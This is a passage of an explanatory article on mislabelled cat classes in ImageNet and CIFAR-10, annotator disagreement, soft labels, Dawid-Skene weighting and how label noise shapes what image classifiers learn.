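The overlap is clearer without the images that OpenCLIP classified as tigers. Of the remaining "tiger cat" images, it classified 75.1% as tabbies, 9.1% as tiger cats and 15.9% as other classes. The figures for the "tabby" class are 76.4%, 8.5% and 15.1%. Judging by OpenCLIP's answers, the "tiger cat" class is the "tabby" class with tigers added. This doesn't prove that the house cats in the two classes look the same, since the model might be unable to distinguish them. It is also weak evidence about the wildcats, which have no class of their own and could have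 received almost any answer.

OpenCLIP's predictions also depend on how the classes are named. When Kisel and colleagues changed the class name "canoe" to "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on that class's validation images rose from 48% to 100%, because all of those images show kayaks. A different name for "tiger cat", such as "striped house cat", might have produced a very different figure from 6.9%.

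A class name can also mislead a model of this kind. *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (2023) tested existing classifiers, without further training, on images found by searching Google for several kinds of cat, with about 50 images of each kind. CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, got 35 of the 50 tabby images wrong. It labelled 14 of them "Madagascar cat", which is a lemur, apparently because the class name contains the word "cat".

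### The Egyptian cat

WordNet's definition of an Egyptian cat, "a domestic cat of Egypt", is almost impossible to apply to a photograph, because a cat in Egypt may look exactly like a cat in another country. An annotator could look for a breed associated with Egypt, such as the spotted Egyptian Mau, but the definition doesn't mention a breed.

Nobody seems to have published a count of what this class contains, so the evidence is indirect. The same Google-image study lists the three most common wrong answers that ten classifiers gave for each kind of cat. "Egyptian cat" appears again and again:

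| Google search | Classifiers with "Egyptian cat" among their three commonest errors | Its share of those classifiers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 9 of 10 | 12–43% |
| Tiger cat | 9 of 10 | 15–49% |
| Leopard cat | 9 of 10 | 11–86% |
| Angora cat | 6 of 10 | 12.5–49% |

These are shares of the errors, so they are larger than they would be as shares of all the images. For tabbies, they amount to between 3 and 12 of the 50 images, which is still a lot of ordinary cats to class as Egyptian cats.

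The most likely explanation is that the "Egyptian cat" class contains many ordinary short-haired cats. A search for "Egyptian cat" would have returned pictures whose captions mentioned Egypt, and workers would have had little basis for rejecting a cat because it didn't look Egyptian. If the class also contains Egyptian Maus, their spots would explain why one classifier, ViT, labelled 38 of the 50 leopard cats "Egyptian cat". ImageNet-1k has no class for leopard cats or Angoras, so a classifier limited to its thousand classes had to assign them to other classes.

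Other explanations are possible. Nobody checked the Google images, so some "tabbies" may have been other cats, and the classifiers may have confused classes whose images are quite distinct. According to the study, a frequent error can indicate either a bias in the classifier or a mistake in the labels.

The images that Google returned for "Egyptian cat" included drawings and photographs of souvenirs, and the classifiers' wrong answers included "mask", "vase", "pedestal" and "comic book". All ten classifiers labelled a few of the images "Mexican hairless", a breed of dog. The researchers describe the cats in these images as thin and rather hairless, so they were probably sphynxes, a Canadian breed with an Egyptian-sounding name. ImageNet's class may not contain the same mixture, because its makers searched the web more than a decade earlier and told workers to reject drawings. But they also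 relied on search engines that matched words, and "Egyptian cat" was already a name for several different things.

### What the ecologists found

The most careful check of ImageNet's animals, by Luccioni and Rolnick, covered 269 classes, all of wild animals. Experts judged whether each class clearly defined a species or group of species, whether it was a single species, and whether it overlapped with another class. They then checked all 50 of each class's validation images, and they also counted toys and drawings.

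Every expert had at least graduate-level training in the relevant field and worked without seeing the others' answers. Two of them reviewed the mammals other than primates, including the cats. Luccioni and Rolnick used the majority answer to each question and counted ties as "yes". A cat label could therefore count as correct even if only one of the two experts accepted it, so the audit probably understates the errors among wild cats.

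The experts judged 12.3% of the images to be wrongly labelled, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. They found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping. Of the 93 mammal classes, they found 2 (2.2%) unclear and 14 (15.1%) overlapping. People evidently have a fairly clear idea of what most mammal names mean, but the list often includes two names for the same animal. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are both classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose.

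Luccioni and Rolnick don't report an error rate for the cat family. No wild cat is among the ten classes with the most errors, but the tenth has an error rate of 60%, so a wild cat class could still have many errors. The audit covered wild animals, so it left out "tiger cat", which counts as a domestic class but also contains wildcats and tigers.

In some of the worst classes, as in "tiger cat", people apparently read an animal's name as a description of what should be in the picture. The kit fox is a species, *Vulpes macrotis*, but "kit" can also mean any young fox, and 92% of the images in its class show young foxes of other species. Over half of the "leaf beetle" images are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves.

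### Remove the tigers or rename the class?

Someone could correct the "tiger cat" class by removing the images that don't fit its WordNet definition, such as those of tigers, or by keeping the images and renaming the class. The first option assumes that the definition determines what the class means, and the second assumes that the images do.

Researchers have used both approaches. For "weasel", Kisel and colleagues suggest a narrower definition that would remove a few images. For "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species, they found that only one of the 50 validation images showed the right animal, while 80% showed domestic ferrets. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) therefore renamed the class "domestic ferret" in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, which raises the share of correct labels from 2% to about 80% without changing any images.

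Volkov and colleagues made this their general policy when they relabelled the whole validation set. Their annotators looked through a class's images before writing its definition, the reverse of the original procedure, and preferred to revise a misleading name rather than discard images. This leaves the dataset intact and lets people keep using images that would otherwise be useless. It also comes close to adopting the label-based definition, because the annotators accept whatever the original procedure collected and then write a description to fit it.

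Renaming a class is a problem when its training and validation images differ. The "canoe" class contains only kayaks in the validation set but mostly canoes in the training set, so the name "kayak" is wrong for most of the training images. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their names and definitions may not fit the training images.

Renaming a class also requires its images to share something that images in the other classes lack. Images of domestic ferrets meet this requirement, but a mixture of tabbies, oncillas and tigers does not. "Striped cat" would describe nearly all of the mixture, but it would overlap with the "tabby" class and include everything in the "tiger" class.

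The tigers should therefore be moved, preferably to the "tiger" class, since they fit neither of WordNet's meanings of "tiger cat". The wildcats are less clear-cut. They are mistakes under the definition ImageNet's makers chose, but if Kisel and colleagues are right about everyday usage, someone who corrected the class to match that usage would keep the wildcats and remove the house cats. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's experts had the same difficulty with crickets. The expert would not personally call a katydid a cricket, but wrote that doing so "isn't necessarily incorrect", because it depends on where one sets the boundary.

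Removing the tigers and wildcats from the "tiger cat" class leaves striped house cats, which are also tabbies. Kisel and colleagues suggest handling the similar overlap between "laptop" and "notebook" by merging the classes or not penalising a model for swapping them. Either would work for the cat classes. Merging is tidier, but it changes the list of classes, so new scores would not be comparable with old ones.

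## What does it mean when annotators disagree about a cat?

When two annotators give the same photograph different labels, the usual remedy is to ask a third. This assumes that the photograph has a right answer and that most people will find it. That assumption holds for some disagreements about cats but not others, depending on why the annotators disagree.

### Four reasons to disagree

Annotators can disagree because one of them slips, for example by clicking "dog" when they meant to click "cat". The photograph may show too little, such as a dark blur under a sofa, so that everyone has to guess. One annotator may know more than another. For example, a breeder can tell a Burmese from other brown cats, but most people can't. Two annotators can also see and know the same things but use the word "cat" differently, so that one calls a lion a cat and the other doesn't.

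| Cause | Example | What would end the disagreement | What more votes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Clicking "dog" for an obvious tabby | Asking the same person again | Outvote the slip |
| Too little information | The dark blur | A better photograph, or the owner's word | Measure how people guess |
| A difference in knowledge | Burmese or another brown cat? | A breeder, or pedigree papers | Favour the commonest belief |
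| A difference in meaning | Is a lion a cat? | A rule about the word | Count who uses it which way |

Votes correct slips very efficiently. Suppose each annotator has a 6% chance of clicking the wrong one of two buttons, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong about 1% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.2%. But suppose instead that only 30% of annotators would recognise a particular Burmese cat. The chance that a majority of three gets it right is

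$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 \approx 0.22$$

and with eleven annotators it falls to about 0.08. The extra votes make the wrong answer more secure, because most of the annotators believe it. ImageNet's vote table from 2009 hinted at this problem, since extra yes votes for a Burmese cat added less certainty than independent mistakes would allow.

### How often people disagree about small pictures

The most thorough measurements use CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. In an informal first attempt, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy classified 400 pictures himself and matched the recorded label on about 94% of them (*Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, 2011). He recognised some animals by a distinctive part, such as a cat's ears, and others only from the context and colours. Varied poses were a particular problem for cats and dogs, because some pictures show only the head or the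 left side of the body.

Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, repeated the test with 60 students and no time limit. Each student classified 1,000 pictures, so every test picture got six answers. The students' average accuracy was 93.91%, almost the same as Karpathy's, and they were least accurate on cats.

The counts from this experiment can be used to check whether the students were just slipping. If every picture had the same 6.1% chance of a wrong answer, the number of pictures that *k* of the six students got wrong would be about

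$$10{,}000 \times \binom{6}{k}(0.061)^k(0.939)^{6-k}$$

| Students who got the picture wrong | Pictures, if mistakes were random | Pictures, as counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,860 | 7,929 |
| One | 2,670 | 1,247 |
| Two | 430 | 398 |
| Three or more | 40 | 426 |

The students evidently made many of their mistakes on the same pictures. All six were wrong about 29 of them, and if their mistakes had been random, they would almost never have all been wrong about even one. Ho-Phuoc says these pictures were hard because people confused categories such as cat and dog, not because the pictures were blurred or noisy. The pictures may still have lacked information, since even a sharp picture of 32 by 32 pixels may have too few pixels to show the shape of a muzzle. Some of the "mistakes" may also be errors in CIFAR-10's labels, like the frog that its makers labelled "cat".

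Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected far more answers. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments of the same 10,000 pictures by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw an enlarged picture surrounded by the ten class names in shuffled order, and clicked one as quickly and accurately as possible. After some practice, each classified 200 pictures, 20 from every class. An obvious picture appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 of 2,571 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. Each picture has between 47 and 63 judgments, 51 on average.

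The workers had no button for "can't tell", so anyone who couldn't make out a picture had to guess. Peterson and colleagues also chose small pictures because people make so few errors on large, clear ones that a few dozen answers would reveal little. CIFAR-10H therefore mostly shows how people label pictures that have too little detail. It contains little evidence about differences in what people mean by "cat", since the ten classes don't include "lion" or "toy".

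The pairs that people confused most were dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks, according to Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measured the disagreement on each picture by its entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i$$

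Here *p* is the share of votes for each class. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes spread evenly over all ten classes. Deer and cats had the highest averages of the ten classes, and when people disagreed about a cat, their votes tended to split between "cat" and "dog". The average over all pictures was only 0.075, roughly what 49 votes for "cat" and two for "dog" would give.

Singh and Pakrashi also report that people were unanimous on just 35.7% of the pictures. This sounds low, but one dissenter in about 51 is enough to break unanimity. If every picture were perfectly clear and each person clicked the wrong button 2% of the time, the chance of a unanimous vote would be

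$$0.98^{51} \approx 0.36$$

so the figure alone is no evidence that the pictures are ambiguous. Peterson and colleagues have better evidence. They found that about 30% of the pictures account for the bulk of the uncertainty, whereas random slips would have spread it evenly.

The way votes divide can also indicate how much detail a picture shows. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10H picture of a cat that most voters, but not all, labelled "cat", and a picture of a deer that voters did not agree on at all. The cat picture probably contained enough detail to narrow down the choice, while the deer picture contained almost none.

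Careless annotators produce a different pattern. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers three cents for every ten CIFAR-10 training pictures they labelled, plus a large bonus for labelling more than the average number. Individual labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, about three times as often as the students' answers. Taking the majority of three labels cut this to 9.03%, close to the 8% or so that independent mistakes would leave, so many of these errors probably were slips. But the remaining errors were uneven across classes. The training set has 5,000 pictures of each class, yet the majority labels included "cat" and "deer" less often than the others.

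### Training on the whole vote

Most projects keep only the winning label. A *soft label* keeps the shares instead, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10H's soft labels by minimising the cross-entropy between the human shares and the program's own probabilities, which for one picture is

$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c)\,\log p_{\text{program}}(c)$$

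If 70% of annotators call a picture "cat" and 30% call it "dog", a soft label records that split. Measured against the soft label, a program that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% has a loss of about 1.39, while one that gives 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61. If the label were simply "cat", the confident program would have the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.36. Soft labels therefore penalise a program for being sure about a picture that people find doubtful, which ordinary labels reward.

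The experiment used eight designs of neural network. Peterson and colleagues trained each on 9,000 CIFAR-10H pictures at a time, once with soft labels and once with the ordinary ones, and then tested both versions on other pictures. The hardest test, ImageNet-Far, included animals only loosely related to the class name, such as ibexes for "deer" and zebras for "horse". These are the averages over the eight designs:

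| Test | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, ordinary labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improve accuracy only slightly, but they have a larger effect on how the programs make mistakes. Programs trained on them were much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones, and their second guesses matched people's about 5% more often. The researchers also gave every picture in a class the same soft label, the average for that class. The programs' probabilities were then less like people's than when each picture had its own label, so the votes must contain information about individual cats as well as the general resemblance between cats and dogs.

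Soft-label training also gave some protection against images altered to fool a classifier. With a simple method of alteration, it improved accuracy for five of the eight designs. A stronger method still reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for ordinary labels, so soft labels would not be enough to make a system secure.

A soft label of 70% "cat" means that 70% of the annotators chose "cat". The animal itself is either a cat or a dog. The label doesn't show why the annotators disagreed, since a blurry image, careless annotators or a dispute about what a word means could all produce the same split. According to TensorFlow, which distributes a copy of CIFAR-10H, the full data include each annotator's ID and reaction time, so a researcher could check whether the people who called a clear cat "dog" were also careless with other images.

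### Working out which annotators to trust

Another approach is to look for the single true label but give some annotators more weight than others. But judging which annotators are reliable requires the true labels, which are what the weights are meant to help find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way round this problem for medical records, where several observers may record a patient's condition differently and nobody knows which record is right.

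Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true class. Each annotator has a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every true class. For example, an annotator might say "cat" for 95% of cats and 10% of dogs. The method starts with a guess at the true classes and then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a page of software documentation, sets out as follows. One step uses the current guess to estimate each annotator's matrix. The other uses the matrices to improve the guess:

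$$\Pr(z = c \mid \text{answers}) \propto p_c \prod_{w} e^{w}[k_w, c]$$

Here *z* is the hidden class, *p* is how common class *c* is, and *e* is the probability that annotator *w* answers *k* when the true class is *c*.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each say whether four brown cats are Burmese. The starting guess for each cat is its share of yes votes.

| Cat | Ann | Ben | Cal | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
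|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 | No | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The starting guesses add up to 5/3 of a Burmese cat and 7/3 of other cats. Ann said yes to every cat with any chance of being Burmese, so her estimated rate of yes answers for Burmese cats is 100%. Ben said yes only to cat 1, so his rate is 2/3 divided by 5/3, or 40%, and Cal's is the same. For other cats, the rates are 4/7 for Ann and 1/7 each for Ben and Cal. The method then compares the two explanations of the votes on cat 4:

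$$\text{Burmese: } \tfrac{5}{12} \times 1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.150 \qquad \text{Other: } \tfrac{7}{12} \times \tfrac{4}{7} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.245$$

The new probability that cat 4 is Burmese is 0.150/(0.150 + 0.245), or 0.38. It passes one half by the fourth round and approaches 1 if the rounds continue. This result reverses a two-to-one vote. The method now treats Ann as infallible and Ben and Cal as each missing two Burmese cats in three.

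We would want this if Ann were a breeder, but four cats are far too few to show that she is. The votes fit equally well if Ben is always right and only cat 1 is Burmese, or if Cal is always right and only cat 2 is. The method arrived at Ann because of its starting point. Hundreds of cats and more annotators would give much stronger evidence about each person.

The model also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true class is known. The students' results on CIFAR-10 contradict this, because hard pictures misled many students at once. *Deep learning from crowds* mentions a 2009 extension that also estimates how difficult each picture is. The extension allows for pictures that are hard for everyone, but it still assumes each picture has one true label.

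### If most annotators call a toy a cat

That assumption causes problems when annotators disagree about what "cat" means. Imagine that five annotators label 40 real cats, 10 plush cats and 50 dogs as "cat" or "not a cat". They make no slips and can see everything clearly. Three of them count plush cats as cats and two don't.

The method initially gives each plush cat a 0.6 probability of being a cat. This rises to about 0.97 after the first round and nearly 1 after the second. The method also estimates that the two stricter annotators miss a fifth of all cats, because they reject 10 of the 50 items it now classifies as cats, although a zoologist would say they made no mistakes.

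If three of the five annotators had been strict, the method would have labelled plush cats "not cat" with the same confidence. It treats the majority's meaning of the word as a fact about the toys, and assigns that answer more certainty than the vote did. The same problem would have arisen with Google's raters, who disagreed about whether a drawn bird is a bird. More annotators would make the estimate steadier, but whether "cat" includes toys would still be a choice about meaning. Someone has to write a rule about toys before using the method to find annotators who misapply it.

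### A cat seen for a sixteenth of a second

People's answers also depend on how long they look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered ImageNet photographs of cats and dogs so that a group of ten classifiers would label the cats as dogs and the dogs as cats. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see the changes but, given enough time, would generally still recognise the original animal.

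In the experiment, a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns followed, which limited how much further the viewer could process the picture. The viewer then pressed a button for "cat" or "dog". Of the 35 participants, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on unaltered ones.

Any visual clutter might have made the pictures harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures with the same alteration added upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 participants were less accurate when the alteration was the right way up, and the difference in average accuracy was too large to put down to chance. The researchers then showed pictures of neither animal, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Participants had to choose between the two animals, and they chose the one the picture had been altered towards more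 often than chance would predict.

The researchers had removed large green lawns as a clue beforehand. Pictures with such lawns nearly always showed dogs, so a viewer could have answered from the colour alone.

The evidence about unhurried viewing is much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues rely mostly on readers looking at the published pictures, and on an email survey of 13 participants. They also show a picture of a cat that already looked rather like a dog and, after being altered, resembles a dog even on a long look. They did not use this picture in the experiment.

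They ask whether they fooled people or actually changed the picture's class. They conclude that the class did not change, because people with no time limit still give the original label. They add that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

The perceptual definition, "what looks like a cat to human viewers", must therefore specify a viewing time as well as a viewer and a question. The same altered photograph could look like a dog to someone who glimpses it and a cat to someone who studies it. Annotators usually get longer than 63 milliseconds. The estimate for ImageNet allowed half a second per judgment, and CIFAR-10H's workers took about 15 minutes for 200 pictures, or at most 4.5 seconds each. The experiment does not show that the alterations would still work at those speeds, but annotators who spend different amounts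 of time on a picture are judging it under different conditions.

### Noise or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as noise around one true label, to be removed by voting or by a model like Dawid and Skene's. Others call it *human label variation* and want datasets to preserve it. In *To See Like a Human* (Beck, 2021), Joshua Peterson, who led the CIFAR-10H study, says that even a perfect model "should be confused, because the world is confusing, intrinsically". But when annotators disagree about a small picture of a cat, the confusion comes from the picture, since the cat's owner has no doubt about what the animal is.

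Much of the argument for preserving disagreement comes from research on text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors, caused by carelessness or misunderstood instructions, from variation, which reflects real ambiguity or personal judgment. It cites a finding that more than 30% of the examples in two human preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. These figures can't be applied to cats and dogs, because two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong, but an animal's species doesn't depend on preference.

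For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same annotators judged statements against a written description and against an image, in either order. With the image, disagreement fell for some statements and rose for others, with no clear decrease overall. The annotators' explanations sometimes changed even when their labels didn't, which confirms that a label alone may not show why an annotator chose it. The study used only statements that earlier annotators had found the text neither supported nor contradicted, so these were harder questions than "Is this a cat?"

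Singh and Pakrashi use CIFAR-10 to argue for preserving disagreement among annotators. They trained eight classifiers on ordinary labels and found that all eight agreed on 50.4% of the test pictures even though people had not been unanimous about them. They call these cases a critical failure because, they argue, people would ask for an expert's opinion, while the classifiers decide confidently.

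Their own figures suggest this is too strong. Most of the classifiers were wrong on only 8 of these 5,044 pictures, and one mistaken vote out of 51 was enough to put a clear picture on the list. They also found that the classifiers' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement (0.24 to 0.35), which is more worrying because it takes account of how divided people were. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the pictures classifiers get wrong tend to be ones people dispute. The two results are compatible, since classifiers can make most of their errors on disputed pictures and still be overconfident about many of those pictures.

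*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume that disagreement is all noise or all information. This seems right for cats, but it leaves open how to tell the two apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes to do so statistically, by separating each item's difficulty from each annotator's lasting habits and from patterns of agreement among particular annotators. In its case study, item difficulty alone could not explain the disagreement, and annotators' lasting habits played a large part.

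Such an analysis would distinguish a person who rejects every lion and every plush cat from one who made a single mistake. CIFAR-10H is poorly suited to it because each worker saw only 20 cats. A suitable dataset would need to show the same people many pictures of the same doubtful kind, and preferably repeat some of them.

A simpler precaution is to report results separately for pictures that people agree on and pictures they don't, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does for models that handle both images and text. Annotator disagreement couldn't explain a classifier's failures on clear pictures of tabbies, but if the classifier failed only on disputed pictures, someone would have to look at them to find out why people disagreed.

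When annotators disagree about what the animal is, as with the blur or the Burmese, their vote stands in for a fact that somebody may know, and a record from the owner or breeder should replace it. Until then, a soft label represents the uncertainty better than a confident guess. Averaging makes little sense when the disagreement is about what "cat" means. If 60% of annotators call a lion a cat, the label "60% cat" expresses a view that none of them holds. Separate labels for "house cat" and "member of the cat family" would let both groups be right.

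## How do wrong labels change what a classifier learns?

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to fit the labels in the file, right or wrong, but the classifier learns only some of the errors. A *random* error can fall on any picture of a class, so nothing in the pixels predicts it, and many such errors tend to cancel out. A *systematic* error recurs on the same recognisable kind of picture, so a classifier can learn it as easily as a correct label.

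### The threshold for "cat"

Take a classifier with two answers, "cat" and "not a cat". Let *h* be the probability that a picture with a given appearance shows a cat. It is close to 1 for a clear tabby, close to 0 for a truck, and somewhere between for a dark blur. Suppose that annotators label a share *a* of all cats "not a cat" and a share *b* of everything else "cat", whatever the picture looks like. The probability *q* that the picture carries the label "cat" is then

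$$q = (1-a)h + b(1-h)$$

The first term covers cats with the correct label, and the second covers other things with the wrong one.

A classifier trained with cross-entropy has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the shares of the labels. With enough pictures it therefore approaches *q*, not *h*, and it answers "cat" when *q* is above 0.5. If *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, that happens when

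$$h > \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}$$

| Cats labelled "not a cat" (*a*) | Other things labelled "cat" (*b*) | The classifier answers "cat" when *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.25, so never |

If annotators mislabel 20% of cats and 20% of other pictures, the classifier gives the same answers as it would with perfect labels, but with less confidence. It gives a clear tabby an 80% chance of being a cat instead of nearly 100%. If annotators miss 30% of cats and make no other mistakes, a picture needs a 71% chance of being a cat to be classified as one, up from 50%. A clear tabby still is, but a blur with a 60% chance no longer is. If they miss 60% of cats, the classifier never answers "cat", because even the clearest tabby is more often labelled "not a cat".

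Someone who knows *a* and *b* can undo the shift without changing any labels. In the third row, a picture with an even chance of showing a cat has a *q* of 0.35, so the classifier should answer "cat" whenever its output is above 0.35. But to find *a* and *b*, someone has to check a sample of the labels against a better source, such as the cats' owners.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how many random labelling errors a neural network can tolerate. They kept all the correctly labelled training images and added copies with labels drawn at random. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network classified more than 90% of the test images correctly after training on 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. On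 ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses about 70% of the time.

The MNIST result can be partly explained by counting labels. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten. Adding one correct label gives the correct digit about 11 of the 101 labels, while each wrong digit has about 10. During training, the random labels push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel, which leaves a weak push towards the correct answer. Because this push is weak, the network needs more data to learn from it. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

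The same counting gives a general limit. Suppose there are *K* classes, and a share *p* of labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other classes. The correct label remains the most common one as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, as the amount of data grows without bound, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy whenever the error rate is below this limit. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In the MNIST test, 90 of every 101 labels (89%) were wrong, just under the ten-class limit.

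Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The network did about as well as before until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. In another test, they took the extra pictures from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of things, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. A few lion pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels would therefore probably do less harm than the same number of mislabelled house cat pictures.

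People's labelling mistakes depend on the particular picture, but in all of these tests the wrong label could depend only on the true class.

### Errors made by people

Wei and colleagues collected labels from paid workers for CIFAR-10's training pictures and found that these labels, called CIFAR-10N, caused difficulties for existing training methods that artificial errors did not. Fewer than one in five of the labels were wrong, far below the 90% limit, so the errors should do little harm if they were random. They probably caused difficulties because they were concentrated in certain kinds of pictures. If most people mistake a particular kind of dark, curled-up cat for a dog, "dog" is the most common label for pictures like it, however low the average error rate is.

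The shortage of "cat" among the majority labels means that the workers missed more of the 5,000 cats than they added by mistake from the 45,000 other pictures:

$$5{,}000\,a > 45{,}000\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a > 9b$$

Such an imbalance raises the threshold. If *a* were 15% and *b* were 1%, a classifier trained to separate cats from everything else would answer "cat" only when *h* was above 0.58. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary from picture to picture, but a classifier trained on these labels would probably still have a somewhat higher threshold for answering "cat".

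### Nine plush cats in ten

Suppose that a project's rule excludes toys, but annotators label 90% of plush cats "cat" and make no other mistakes. A plush cat has an *h* of 0 under this rule, so its *q* equals *b*, which is 0.9. The classifier learns to answer "cat" for plush cats with 90% confidence.

This would be hard to see from the dataset's overall error rate. If plush cats make up one in a hundred of the pictures that don't show cats, the average value of *b* is only 0.9%, and putting that average into the formula gives a threshold of 0.495. The errors would hardly matter for pictures of trucks and tabbies, but the classifier would be wrong about every plush cat.

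More data makes a classifier more likely to learn a mistake that most annotators make. Suppose annotators wrongly label 60% of plush cats "cat". If the training set contains five plush cats, there is a 68% chance that most of them carry the wrong label. If it contains 101, the chance is about 98%. A larger dataset labelled in the same way gives the classifier better evidence of how annotators label images, which helps when their mistakes are random but not when most of them misapply the rule.

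This calculation assumes that the classifier can distinguish plush cats from real ones. If it can't, it will probably classify plush cats as cats even when all the labels are correct, because real cats far outnumber them.

### Tabbies, tigers and tiger cats

Correct labels outnumber both kinds of mistake in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, but one of them only barely. Kisel and colleagues attribute ImageNet's wrong labels partly to how its makers built it, as well as to random noise. Their OpenCLIP predictions sort the images roughly by appearance and can be converted into counts by assuming 1,300 training images per class.

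| OpenCLIP's answer | Labelled "tabby" | Labelled "tiger cat" | Labelled "tiger" | Share with the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 993 | 744 | 1 | 57% |
| Tiger cat | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% |
| Tiger | 0 | 309 | 1,290 | 81% |

About 309 images that look like tigers are labelled "tiger cat", compared with 1,290 labelled "tiger". Because the correct label is about four times as common, a classifier trained on these images should still predict "tiger", but with about 81% confidence instead of nearly 100%. This agrees with the results from GoogLeNet, the older classifier, which predicted "tiger" for 11 tigers labelled "tiger cat".

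Of about 1,737 images in the two house-cat classes that look like tabbies, about 43% are labelled "tiger cat". A classifier that relies only on the coat can match at most about 57% of these labels, by always answering "tabby". More training images with the same mix of labels would not raise that limit. Even among the images that OpenCLIP called "tiger cat", "tabby" is the more common label, so a classifier that used only these three appearances would never answer "tiger cat".

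The figures depend on several assumptions besides the size of the classes. OpenCLIP may have misjudged what some images look like. Other classes, especially "Egyptian cat", probably contain tabbies too, which would lower the 57%. The limit applies only to new pictures with the same mixture of labels, since a large network can memorise the labels of its training pictures.

The most doubtful assumption is that only the animal's appearance predicts the label. The two house-cat classes came from different searches, so their photographs may differ in background or style, and a classifier could use such differences to exceed 57%. It would then predict ImageNet's labels better without recognising coats any better. The same could happen with the tigers. They tend to be small in the pictures labelled "tiger cat", so a classifier might learn to label close-ups of tigers "tiger" and distant tigers "tiger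 cat". The 1,290 correct labels would not prevent this, because most of them would be on close-ups.

### Do trained classifiers repeat the mistakes?

ReImageNet, the new set of validation labels, makes it possible to look for copied mistakes across all the classes. Volkov and colleagues give each model's accuracy separately for images whose original label they accepted and images whose original label they rejected. These are the results for images with one correct label:

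| Model | Original label accepted (28,685 images) | Original label rejected (2,763 images) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 is much more accurate than GPT-5.4 when the original label is right, but less accurate when it is wrong. This is what we would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of the labels' mistakes, although GPT-5.4's accuracy also falls steeply when the label is wrong.

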